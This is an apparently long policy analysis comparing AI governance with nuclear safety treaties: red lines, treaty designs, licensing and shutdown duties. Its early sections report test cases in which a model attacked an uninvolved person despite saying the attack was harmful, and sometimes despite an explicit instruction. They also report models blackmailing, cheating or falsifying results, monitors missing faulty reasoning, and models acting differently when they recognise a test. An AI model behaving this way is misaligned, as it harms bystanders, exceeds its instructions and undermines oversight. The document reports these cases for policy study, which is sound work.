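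A second experiment tested whether asking a model about an action is a good substitute for watching what it does. The researchers restarted the July task in simulation, just before the attack, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the target was a real person outside the exercise. The more of this information Mythos 5 had, the more often it said, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. It still attacked in every run when it resumed the task. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models compared also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people.

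So an interview and a practical test can give opposite results for the same model. Monitoring may not be independent either. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a separate incident in which, by Anthropic's analysis, the company's monitor would probably have missed the problem because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. Two checks that share a blind spot like this are little better than one.

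The investigation is limited to cybersecurity tasks, where attacking something is part of the job. It also relies heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour. The investigators suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for completing tasks and so biased its reasoning towards whatever allowed it to continue. They call their evidence for this indirect because they did not have the details of its training.

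Other studies disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test, saying so and acting on it, and cites studies in which models that mentioned a test refused more harmful requests. But Knecht and colleagues found that mentioning a test had little effect on behaviour, according to the literature review in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). The review also describes a more hopeful result from Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users.

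*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside organisation declined to assess an advanced model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. Li and colleagues recommend a milder response, in which developers publish an awareness score next to each safety result to show how recognisable the test was. The score would not correct the failure rate, but it would warn readers not to treat that rate like the failure rate of a pump.

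### Misalignment as an engineering accident

Many of these findings fit the view that misalignment is an engineering fault. Developers choose how to train these systems, and no developer gains from a model that attacks strangers or falsifies its results. Companies therefore share an interest in learning from one another's failures, as nuclear operators do. Differences in cheating between models also suggest that training choices matter. If so, the remedy is better training and better tests, and describing the models as scheming may distract from both.

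It is hard to confirm that a repair has worked. If a developer trains a model on the failures that tests reveal, the model may learn to behave well everywhere or only in tests, and its test score would be the same either way. Someone who holds the engineering view can treat this as one more engineering problem, but they would need more evidence than the usual reliability figures.

### Misalignment as an adversary inside the plant

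Others compare a misaligned system to a disloyal employee. The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) explains that insiders are dangerous because they have access, authority or knowledge that outsiders lack, and because they can choose the weakest target and the best moment. An AI agent with a company's passwords and permission to act on its behalf may have all these advantages.

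Anthropic made the comparison in 2025 after experiments in which models from every major developer it tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage when they met obstacles to their goals. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces the company's statement that this behaviour came "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning". The scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time. AISI's later account of Mythos 5 is less sinister and attributes the model's bad reasoning to a strong focus on finishing its task.

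Motive may not matter much when choosing protections. The IAEA's guide covers both insiders who mean harm and unwitting ones exploited by someone else, and some of the same precautions work against both. An operator can limit each person's access, require two people for sensitive jobs and set up several layers of barriers. A developer can do much the same with an AI agent without first deciding whether it has intentions.

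Some of the guide's methods transfer badly to AI systems. It recommends checking an applicant's identity, work history and trustworthiness, and it says most non-violent insiders would probably give up if they were likely to be identified. An AI system has no work history and no job or freedom to lose. The two-person rule also loses much of its value if copies of the same model fill both roles, because they may make the same mistake. However, researchers can put a model back into the same situation hundreds of times with small changes, as AISI did, which a plant manager cannot do with an employee.

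Treating every failure as a security matter would also discourage disclosure, because security depends partly on secrecy. A company that regards its model's misbehaviour as confidential will not warn others who use similar training methods. It is probably sensible to design the checks as if the system might react to them, and to share the findings as one would after an accident.

### Harm from competition and institutions

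Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who study AI policy, object to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse, which was already the usual practice by 2019. They argue that this division focuses attention on the last step before the harm, either a person misusing the system or the system malfunctioning. In their view, the more important cause is often the earlier pressures on the people who made the decisions, and they call the risk from these pressures structural risk.

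Their historical example is the railways of 1914. Timetables for moving troops depended on one another, so a government that feared war had to mobilise quickly and completely or risk being too late. On one reading, which historians dispute, this helped turn a crisis into a world war, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. AI might have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. If it made missile submarines easier to find, a government might fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to strike first. The resulting war would not have to involve an AI system.

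The Uber crash shows how such pressures can cause what looks like an ordinary accident. Besides worrying about competitors, the engineers felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Better engineers might have helped, but the pressure to take risks would have remained. The same applies when a rival's upcoming release leads a developer to release a system that has failed a safety test.

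The term "structural" can obscure who is to blame. Shah observed in the online discussion that it suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. At Uber, particular people switched off the brake, and we can hold them responsible while still asking why switching it off seemed reasonable to them.

Nuclear safety law already deals with some structural causes, for example by requiring regulators to be separate from the bodies that promote nuclear energy. An AI regulator with the same independence could resist some of the commercial pressure on developers.

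A national regulator could do much less about competition between governments, because it cannot remove pressure that comes from another country. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected his country to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from "operating at machine speed". Two governments in that position could each understand the risk of accidents and deploy the weapons anyway.

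## The argument for a safety convention alongside a ban on AI misuse

The case for a second AI treaty has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A misuse ban applies only to forbidden purposes.
2. A developer with lawful purposes can still build a dangerously misaligned system.
3. The harm from such a system can cross borders.
4. National law alone will not prevent this harm, because competition rewards haste.
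5. States therefore need a second regime, for AI harm that nobody intended.

All four premises are at least partly true, but the argument needs some revision. The bans that campaigners propose already cover more than forbidden purposes. If competition does reward haste, a treaty modelled on the Convention on Nuclear Safety would probably be too weak to prevent it.

### What the proposed red lines already cover

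The best-known proposal for a ban is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it at the UN in September 2025. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions against "universally unacceptable risks". More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state.

The Call's website gives examples of red lines and divides them into uses and behaviours, though the Call itself names none. The forbidden uses include mass surveillance and putting an AI system in charge of launching nuclear weapons. These rules concern what people do with a system, so they fit premise 1.

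The Call already covers loss of control, at least in two of its behaviour examples. One would prohibit systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The other would prohibit developing any system that people could not immediately shut down if they lost control of it. A company could break either rule without intending any harm, for example while building a customer service agent.

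Other proposals also address the two dangers together. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a series of meetings between leading AI scientists, warns of risks "from misuse and loss of control". *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, compares limits on AI behaviour to the protections that prevent reactor meltdowns. It calls for developers to show in advance, with high confidence, that their systems will stay within the limits.

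Premise 1 still holds in a narrower form, because a list of red lines covers only the behaviour that someone thought to include. The Call's example on hacking would prohibit the uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. During a test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack one uninvolved software developer. A much weaker agent that could not disrupt a power grid could do the same without crossing a red line. The hospital model that confused pounds with kilograms would not cross one either.

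A longer list would help only to a limited extent. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed possible additions at a meeting in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) records proposals to ban models that keep changing their own weights while in use, to deny advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on, and to ban hidden communication between AI systems. These proposals are close to engineering rules, since they forbid a design feature because of what it might lead to. The participants also recognized that some limits would be hard to set. Any limit on self-improvement, for example, would look arbitrary because AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems.

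Banned behaviors are also difficult to define. The OECD site's article considers a ban on "power-seeking" and suggests defining it as an action that gives a system "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". Under that definition, the ban might prohibit an agent from renting a faster server to finish its work on time. Self-replication is easier to define because it involves identifiable steps.

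A realistic ban would cover forbidden purposes and a short list of forbidden behaviours. It would leave out other unintended harm and include few rules for testing or supervising systems that comply with it. These gaps support adding a safety convention, provided that the remaining harm is serious.

### Whether governments believe in the danger

Premise 2 would be easy to defend without the word "dangerously". The British government's tests have shown that lawful companies build models that cheat and attack strangers without being told to. But no AI system has yet caused an unintended disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and governments may not agree that one could.

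Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, objected that nobody had shown a credible way for AI to destroy the world. He argued from nuclear history that states act together only after they agree that a threat is credible. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, wrote that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI, and that fears of one were distracting people from the harm AI was already doing to ethnic minorities and other vulnerable groups.

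Both articles date from June 2023, before the tests of Mythos 5 and similar models. The newer evidence is only a partial answer to them, because it shows misaligned behaviour but no catastrophe.

Senior officials now speak as if the threat were credible. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, warned of existential risk in September 2026 and called for international red lines, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. He also wanted independent verification and common safety limits, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026). Singapore proposed a framework convention on AI safety at the UN General Assembly, where its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, spoke on 26 September. According to the Call's website, the American and Chinese presidents discussed the need for limits on AI at their 2026 summit.

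A speech commits Singapore to little, though, and it would give up much less under such a treaty than the United States or China. The experts in London thought that any universal rule on loss of control would need those two countries to coordinate, which they considered difficult in the current climate. On 24 November, the UN secretary-general asked governments to put AI safety protections in place within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That year would end almost eleven months after the Call's deadline.

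Stewart's lesson also applies to the nuclear safety treaties, but they required agreement on much less. Governments had to believe that an accident in one country could contaminate another, as Chernobyl had shown, but not that a reactor could end civilisation. The Call takes a similar approach. It warns of losing "meaningful human control" and does not mention extinction. A government can worry about losing control without holding any view on whether AI could wipe out humanity.

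Countries may still not agree to a safety convention until there has been an accident. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, want a treaty that prevents harm, but concede that people may respond only to harm they have seen. They recommend that countries set up incident reporting first, so that smaller failures become known before a large one happens.

### When the harm crosses a border

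Unlike radioactive fallout, which crosses borders without permission, most AI systems enter a country because somebody there wants to use them. If a hospital in Kenya wants to buy an American model to calculate drug doses, Kenya can require tests first and refuse the model if it fails. To prevent dosing errors from such a model, Kenya needs a competent regulator more than a treaty.

An agent that runs in the United States and breaks into a Kenyan company's servers is different, because Kenya never had the chance to refuse it. The same is true of a system that copies itself onto computers abroad. Premise 3 is strongest for systems like these, which can act over the internet against people who never chose to use them.

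Scholefield and colleagues claim more broadly that harm from AI cannot be contained within national borders. The claim has some merit even for products that countries import willingly. Kenya's regulator can test a model that Kenyan banks want to use, but it cannot easily find out whether banks in forty other countries use the same model and might all sell the same assets on the same day. The article on the OECD site gives financial crises as one example of how AI failures might spread.

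An AI safety convention could cover only systems that might seriously harm people in countries that had no say in their use, just as the Convention on Nuclear Safety leaves out research reactors.

### Whether national law is enough

The strongest reason to doubt premise 4 is that only a handful of countries are home to companies that train the most capable models. If those countries regulated well, everybody else would benefit without a treaty. Some regulation already exists. For example, the European Union's AI Act sets a threshold above which it treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk.

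According to premise 4, those governments will not regulate strictly enough, because each fears falling behind. A small example with invented numbers shows when this is true. Suppose two rival governments each choose strict or lax rules for their AI developers. If one is lax while the other is strict, the lax one gains a lead worth 3 points and the strict one loses 3. Each government that chooses lax rules also creates a risk of accidents that lowers both countries' scores by 2 points. The table gives the first country's score.

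| | Rival is strict | Rival is lax |
|---|---|---|
| First country is strict | 0 | −5 |
| First country is lax | +1 | −4 |

A government scores one point more with lax rules than with strict ones, whatever its rival does. Both governments therefore choose lax rules and end up with −4 each, although each would have had 0 if both had been strict. A treaty could help in this situation.

Now suppose the accident risk subtracts 4 points instead of 2. Against a strict rival, being lax scores 3 − 4 = −1, while being strict scores 0. Against a lax rival, being lax scores −8 and being strict scores −7. Strict rules are better in both cases, so each government would choose them out of self-interest. In general, a country gains from lax rules only if the lead benefits it more than the accident risk from its own lax rules harms it.

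Nuclear power is usually closer to the second case, because a country gains little over its rivals by running a dangerous plant and would usually suffer most from an accident. Whether AI is closer to the first case depends partly on how dangerous governments believe it is. A government that shares Afina and Lewis's doubts about catastrophe has less reason to hold back while a competitor moves ahead. So disagreement about premise 2 makes premise 4 more likely to be true.

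The premise has some support beyond invented numbers. AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned in September that the world "cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety". The experts in London thought that companies might threaten to withdraw their services from places with strict rules, and that governments would cite national security to escape the rules themselves. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a theoretical model in which races between closely matched rivals are particularly dangerous. In that model, spending more on safety can increase the risk, because it encourages competitors to release less mature systems sooner. However, these predictions do not measure how much competition has weakened any country's rules.

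If premise 4 is right, it creates a problem for the nuclear model. In the first example, a government that promises strict rules but secretly keeps lax ones still scores +1. A treaty that relies on national reports and questions about them would not change this. The Convention on Nuclear Safety can work without inspectors partly because governments have so little to gain from cheating. Rivals in an AI race would want to check each other's behaviour, which would require something closer to nuclear safeguards.

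### Treaties that limit training

Some proposals would build such checks into a single treaty that limits how powerful AI systems can become. If that treaty worked, it would reduce both misuse and unintended harm, and might make a separate safety convention unnecessary.

These proposals usually measure training by the number of calculations it takes, in floating-point operations (FLOP). More calculations tend to produce a more capable model and require large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count.

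The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence, has drafted a detailed treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) and any further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the government concerned would have to notify a new international agency beforehand and let it examine the code and data. If the agency did not reply within 30 days, the run could go ahead. Smaller runs would need no approval.

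The draft would ban companies from training new models with 10²⁴ FLOP or more. EU law treats a model as a systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, so the ban would include new models of that size. The agency's council could make exceptions by a two-thirds vote, such as for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

Whatever their purpose, anyone who exceeds the draft's limits without permission would count as trying to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nuclear safeguards treat a secret enrichment plant in much the same way.

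To enforce the limits, the agency would track chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building. The agency would follow new AI chips from the factory to where they are installed and would require 14 days' notice before anyone moved them. At declared sites it could post inspectors, install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the reported work on its own computers to check the results. If it could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

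If the agency suspected a hidden site, it could demand access within 24 hours with the approval of a majority of its 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on this council but no veto. A country leaving the treaty would have to give twelve months' notice, compared with three under the NPT, and give up or disable its large chip clusters before it left.

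Somebody could break the draft's limit on further training, 10²³ FLOP, with hardware that nobody monitors. The largest cluster that escapes declaration has 16 H100s, each performing up to 990 trillion operations a second, for a total of about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At full speed, it would reach the limit in 73 days. Chips rarely run at full speed, and at 40% it would take six months. Reaching the draft's higher limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, would take two years even at full speed, which leaves inspectors plenty of time to find the cluster. MIRI describes its numbers as guesses that need more study.

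A more serious gap is that the treaty limits training but lets companies keep running the models they already have. The agency could require tests of models trained under the treaty, but not of older models left unchanged. An agent that attacks strangers today could continue to do so. Even this very strict treaty would not replace safety rules, because someone would still have to make the operators of existing systems prevent accidents.

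Scholefield and colleagues propose a less drastic treaty, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The earlier proposals they reviewed set the first threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. They would instead have national AI safety institutes set the threshold and revise it as methods improve.

The institutes would test models above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to the models' internal workings. Private auditors would check each developer's security and management. Development could continue unless the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, "whether due to loss of control, other malfunction risks, or malicious use", in which case governments would have to ensure that it paused. To catch cheating, countries would monitor chip sales and electricity use, cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used, and inspectors could visit sites. The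 treaty would ideally cover military systems too.

So one treaty can address both misuse and misalignment, and for weaker models a single test may be enough. A model that cannot design a dangerous virus will not design one for a terrorist or by mistake. Once a model has that ability, the risk of misuse depends on who can use it, while the risk of misalignment depends on how it behaves when nobody has asked for harm. Limiting access helps prevent misuse but does little about misalignment. Behavioural tests may not settle whether a model is misaligned, because the model may recognise them. Scholefield and colleagues quote AISI's view that such tests cannot currently certify a system as safe.

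A single treaty would therefore need separate rules for the two kinds of harm. MIRI expects that in practice different treaties would cover different parts of its draft, and it cites nuclear weapons agreements as the precedent.

### Whether safety rules would make dangerous development respectable

The Convention on Nuclear Safety assumes that countries may run reactors. An AI version might similarly imply that developers may build ever more powerful systems as long as they follow the rules. If the right response is to stop building them, a safety convention could use up the political effort that a halt requires and give governments an excuse to refuse one. MIRI advises against starting with smaller steps because it thinks the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand".

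Singapore's foreign minister, Balakrishnan, considers it too late to ask for a pause because the United States and China are both accelerating AI development. He thinks institutions that set standards would do more good, as Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. If he is right that no pause is coming, opposing a safety convention would not slow development and would only leave it with fewer rules.

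Safety rules and a ban can overlap, because safety rules can include a duty to stop. The Convention on Nuclear Safety contains a weak version of this duty for old plants. The article on the OECD's site proposes a much stricter version, in which developers would have to prove that their systems will not cross a red line or start again. According to the article, developers "probably" could not prove this for many current language models. A convention with that burden of proof might halt as much development as MIRI's ban.

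The objection is therefore strongest against a weak convention that requires only reports and reasonable efforts. Unfortunately, the large AI powers are most likely to accept a convention of this kind.

### How researchers use the nuclear comparison

People who compare AI with nuclear technology usually think of weapons and inspections. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works on the lessons of nuclear history for AI. She sorts them into works on early attempts to control a new technology, international strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Power plants appear mainly in the domestic group, where researchers study national regulators, liability rules and incident reports. The works on international institutions draw mostly on the IAEA and arms control. Little of this research examines the treaties under which states answer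 to one another for the safety of their power plants.

*Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* (Cha, 2024) is an exception because it starts from the IAEA's nuclear safety rules. Hatz also cites Cha's work among the studies that warn that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear material.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists the nuclear safety treaties with the NPT under the heading "Nuclear Safety". The report, by a group with many Chinese members and a co-leader from Cambridge University, draws a single lesson from all four treaties, that governance should be "both coercive and cooperative". But the coercion comes from the NPT and its safeguards, while the safety treaties have almost none. A reader might wrongly conclude that international inspectors can close a dangerous reactor. The report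 does say that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions.

The popular idea of an "IAEA for AI" is similarly one-sided. The chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, have both cited the IAEA as a model. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage describes an AI version of safeguards, in which an institution would know where the world's largest data centres are and could inspect them, much as the IAEA monitors enriched uranium. Brundage adds that the situation in Iran shows why such an institution would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI. Wasil makes a related point in Lawfare about Syria and Russia, where the agencies that verify arms treaties also had difficulties.

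### Which objections apply to safety conventions

The most detailed criticism of the comparison comes from Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They argue that AI has no equivalent of plutonium, an ingredient a group of countries can withhold from everyone else. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have taken many to China, other manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. AI also has far more uses than nuclear technology. And while a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, the value of AI rises gradually with its quality, so there is no obvious place to draw a line.

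Most of these objections work better against AI safeguards than against an AI safety convention:

| Objection | AI safeguards | AI safety convention |
|---|---|---|
| No scarce ingredient to control | Serious, though few companies make the best chips | Hardly applies, since the nuclear safety treaties do not ration uranium |
| Software spreads easily | Serious, because inspectors cannot count copies | Partly applies, because regulators can supervise a developer but not everyone who has downloaded its model |
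| AI has too many uses | Serious | Partly applies, because the treaty must define which systems it covers |
| Governments disagree about the danger | Serious | Serious, though they would have to agree on less |
| AI changes faster than treaties | Serious | Serious, unless the parties can update detailed rules without ratification |

The first objection has a reply even for safeguards. Hatz cites Baker (2023), who studied how states verified nuclear arms agreements and argues that AI verification could become about as manageable if countries concentrate on chips and develop the methods early. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and controlling them achieves less once a developer has published a model's weights.

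Among the critics of the non-proliferation model, Afina and Lewis suggest something like the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged releases and thorough audits, along with a scientific panel like the one on climate change. Horowitz and Kahn also mention the drug regulator, and add the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel. The drug regulator and the aviation organization exist largely to prevent accidents with products that people want to use. Someone could therefore accept everything these critics say about non-proliferation and still want an AI safety convention, perhaps one stricter than the nuclear model, since aviation has binding international standards.

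Their objections weaken the argument more if premise 4 is true. If rivals will sign a safety convention only when they can check on one another, they will need to verify chips and training, and the convention will face the same difficulties as safeguards.

### One treaty, two treaties or two agencies

Governments could put both sets of rules in one treaty, write two treaties and give them to one agency, or create two separate bodies.

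A single treaty would need only one negotiation and one register of chips. It would also let investigators start work on an incident of unknown cause without first deciding which rules applied. The software developer whom Mythos 5 tried to attack, for example, could hardly have told whether a person had ordered the attack.

The main weakness of a single treaty covering both AI safety and misuse is that a country that rejected one half would stay out of both, as India and Pakistan would probably have done with a combined nuclear treaty. Companies and governments would also have less reason to admit mistakes if their reports could lead to punishment. This would be a particular problem under MIRI's draft, which allows members to destroy another country's AI hardware as a last resort.

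A framework convention would make the choice less all-or-nothing. States would first sign general commitments and then negotiate more specific agreements, called protocols, as they did on climate change. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the legal scholars Villalobos and Maas favour this approach for AI. They recognise that the result might be too vague, and recommend listing the planned protocols at the start, with deadlines. Singapore has also proposed a framework convention.

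Putting a safety convention and a misuse ban under one agency would resemble the nuclear arrangement. The case for a shared agency is stronger for AI than for nuclear power because the two kinds of AI inspection overlap more. Counting a nuclear plant's fuel rods reveals little about whether its sea wall is adequate, but a team that checks whether a model helps people make weapons needs much the same access, secure computers and expertise as one that checks whether the model sabotages its user's work.

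Such an agency would need a rule about what information its two halves may share. If a company's confidential report of a malfunction went straight to the people investigating misuse, the company would report less. The agency should probably not also promote AI. The IAEA both promotes and controls nuclear technology, a double mission that Law and Ho discuss and that the Convention on Nuclear Safety rules out for national regulators.

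Two separate bodies would protect confidential reports best, and each could start as soon as its own supporters were ready. This is already happening to some extent. According to the Call's website, the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban has begun to list the ways AI could help people make such weapons. The website also suggests that the existing network of national AI safety institutes could help verify red lines, and the same network could take on safety reviews. But two bodies would send the same few companies overlapping requests, and each might leave an unexplained incident to the other.

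Two treaties, or two protocols, under one agency seem like the best design in theory, because countries could consent to each separately while the agency's experts worked on both. Two separate bodies seem more practical, however, since governments would only have to give new tasks to existing organisations.

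## What an AI safety convention could take from the nuclear one

Most duties in the Convention on Nuclear Safety concern procedure, so states could adapt them to AI without first agreeing on how to make an AI system safe. The European Union, the United States and China already check advanced models in some way. But these checks mostly begin when a company releases a model, and no treaty requires governments to account to each other for how well they supervise their developers.

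| Nuclear duty | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Licensing | A developer needs a licence to train, use or release a model above a set level of capability |
| Independent regulator | The body that grants licences neither promotes AI nor depends on the models it judges |
| Operator responsibility | The developer answers for the model's behaviour, even if a regulator has approved it |
| Safety assessment before operation | The developer assesses the model in writing before its own staff start to use it |
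| Shutdown | The developer can stop every copy it runs, and a regulator can order it to |
| Peer review | Each government reports on its supervision, and the others question it |

### Licences in Europe, America and China

An AI licence, like a nuclear one, would have to cover several stages. After training a model, a company can use it internally for months. It can then offer it as an online service, which it can later withdraw, or publish the weights. Because published weights cannot be recalled, revoking a licence afterwards achieves little, so the regulator would have to decide before publication.

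A company can put a general-purpose model on the EU market without a licence, but it must meet the duties in the AI Act. For the most advanced models, these include addressing the risk of loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model for testing and order corrections. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Under its safety chapter, they assess serious risks and send the AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models.

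The American system is formally voluntary. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. This part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

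Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the public lost access to them until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, although the two think tanks have quite different politics. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

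The American system is a poor template for a safety licence. The White House completed its testing framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The legal basis is also weak. Just Security points out that a mandatory licence would need an existing statute or a new law from Congress. And because the threshold measures hacking ability, a model that is poor at hacking but often ignores its users' instructions could fall below it.

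China requires companies to assess and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, describes this as a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may say. Rules about speech would not catch a model that sabotages its user's code. China's AI Safety Governance Framework comes closer to covering that risk. The World Internet Conference lists it among Chinese documents that address loss of control, but its guidelines are not binding.

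The James Madison Institute also warns that a government with the power to approve models can extract concessions from the companies that make them. Nuclear regulators have similar power over electricity companies, but a government has more reason to abuse it when voters talk with the product. Published criteria and a right of appeal to a court would reduce the risk of abuse.

### A regulator with no stake in the product

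The NSA would not meet the nuclear convention's independence requirement, because an intelligence agency has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. The order that gives the NSA the task also makes promoting AI innovation national policy.

The AI Office does better because a law defines its powers. A panel of 60 independent experts advises it, and people who work with AI companies can report violations to it through a secure channel. But its new scientific adviser will work on "innovation and adoption" as well as testing models, so the office has not fully separated promotion from supervision either.

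An independent regulator that published its reasons would have given outsiders some way to judge whether the withdrawal of Anthropic's models was legitimate. The Defense Department was already fighting the company in court over whether to label it a supply chain risk. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that this feud, more than any danger from the model, explained the withdrawal. The Center for American Progress is also suspicious of the government's motives but accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

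### Who answers for a model

A nuclear plant normally has one licence holder. When Mythos 5 tried to attack an uninvolved software developer in July 2026, Anthropic had trained the model and AISI was running it in a test, so either could be called the operator.

A workable rule would make the developer responsible for the model's tendencies and the deployer responsible for the access they give it. For example, a hospital that lets an agent read patient records should limit which ones it can read, and the developer should tell the hospital if the agent tends to get around such limits.

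EU law already distinguishes the providers of AI systems from those who deploy them. Companies that build products on another company's model can also report that company to the AI Office. Models with published weights are harder to regulate. If thousands of people download and retrain a model, the original developer cannot know what each version does, and most of those people could not afford a proper safety assessment. A convention could require the developer to assess the effects of retraining before it publishes the weights, but nobody would supervise the retrained versions.

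### Assessment before anyone uses the model

The AI equivalent of starting up a reactor is a model's first use inside the company, which may come long before release. The American access period counts back from the date partners get the model, and the Chinese rules apply to services for the public. According to the law firm Cooley, the AI Act covers companies that place AI on the EU market or whose systems produce output used there. A model used only inside the company that developed it may therefore get little or no outside checking.

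This gap matters because developers use their models to build better ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR called both figures uncertain.

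Some outside assessment already happens voluntarily. In 2025 Anthropic argued in a pilot report that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. It let METR read the full text and publish a critique, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025). In May 2026, METR found that another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions (METR, 2026).

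In November, METR reviewed Anthropic's August report and agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. However, METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

This exchange is the nearest thing AI has to a reactor's safety assessment, where the operator makes the case and someone else checks it. But a nuclear regulator can refuse permission if the case is weak, while METR can only publish its disagreement, and only as long as developers keep giving it access. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, says voluntary company reports have "proven insufficient" and wants outsiders to see more of what developers do with their models internally.

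### Switching a system off

Governments have some power to order a shutdown. The AI Office can require corrections, up to withdrawing a model from the market. In June 2026, the US government removed a model from public use within days, though it had to use a law written to control exports. Members of Congress have since introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. Anthropic itself has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

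These powers mostly stop a company from selling a model. The company could still use it internally, where a misaligned agent may have more passwords and fewer people watching it than it would at a customer's company.

Article 16 of the nuclear convention requires a new plant to test its emergency plans before it operates above a low power level, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' copy of the text. An AI convention could similarly require a developer to stop every running copy of a new model in a drill while the model still has only limited access to the company's systems. The drill would show whether the company knew where all its copies were, though it would not prove that the model could never escape.

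### Peer review without a treaty

Several governments have set up institutes that test AI models, and the United States helped launch an international network of them in 2024. Members have tested advanced models together. Germany has since founded its own institute. China was not a founding member, although a body in Beijing calls itself Beijing-AISI.

The network could supply reviewers for a convention, but its members currently examine AI models rather than how governments regulate them. Under the nuclear convention, governments review one another's supervision of nuclear plants, asking whether a regulator has enough staff, whether it ever refuses permission, and what it did after the last accident.

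### No agreed test for alignment

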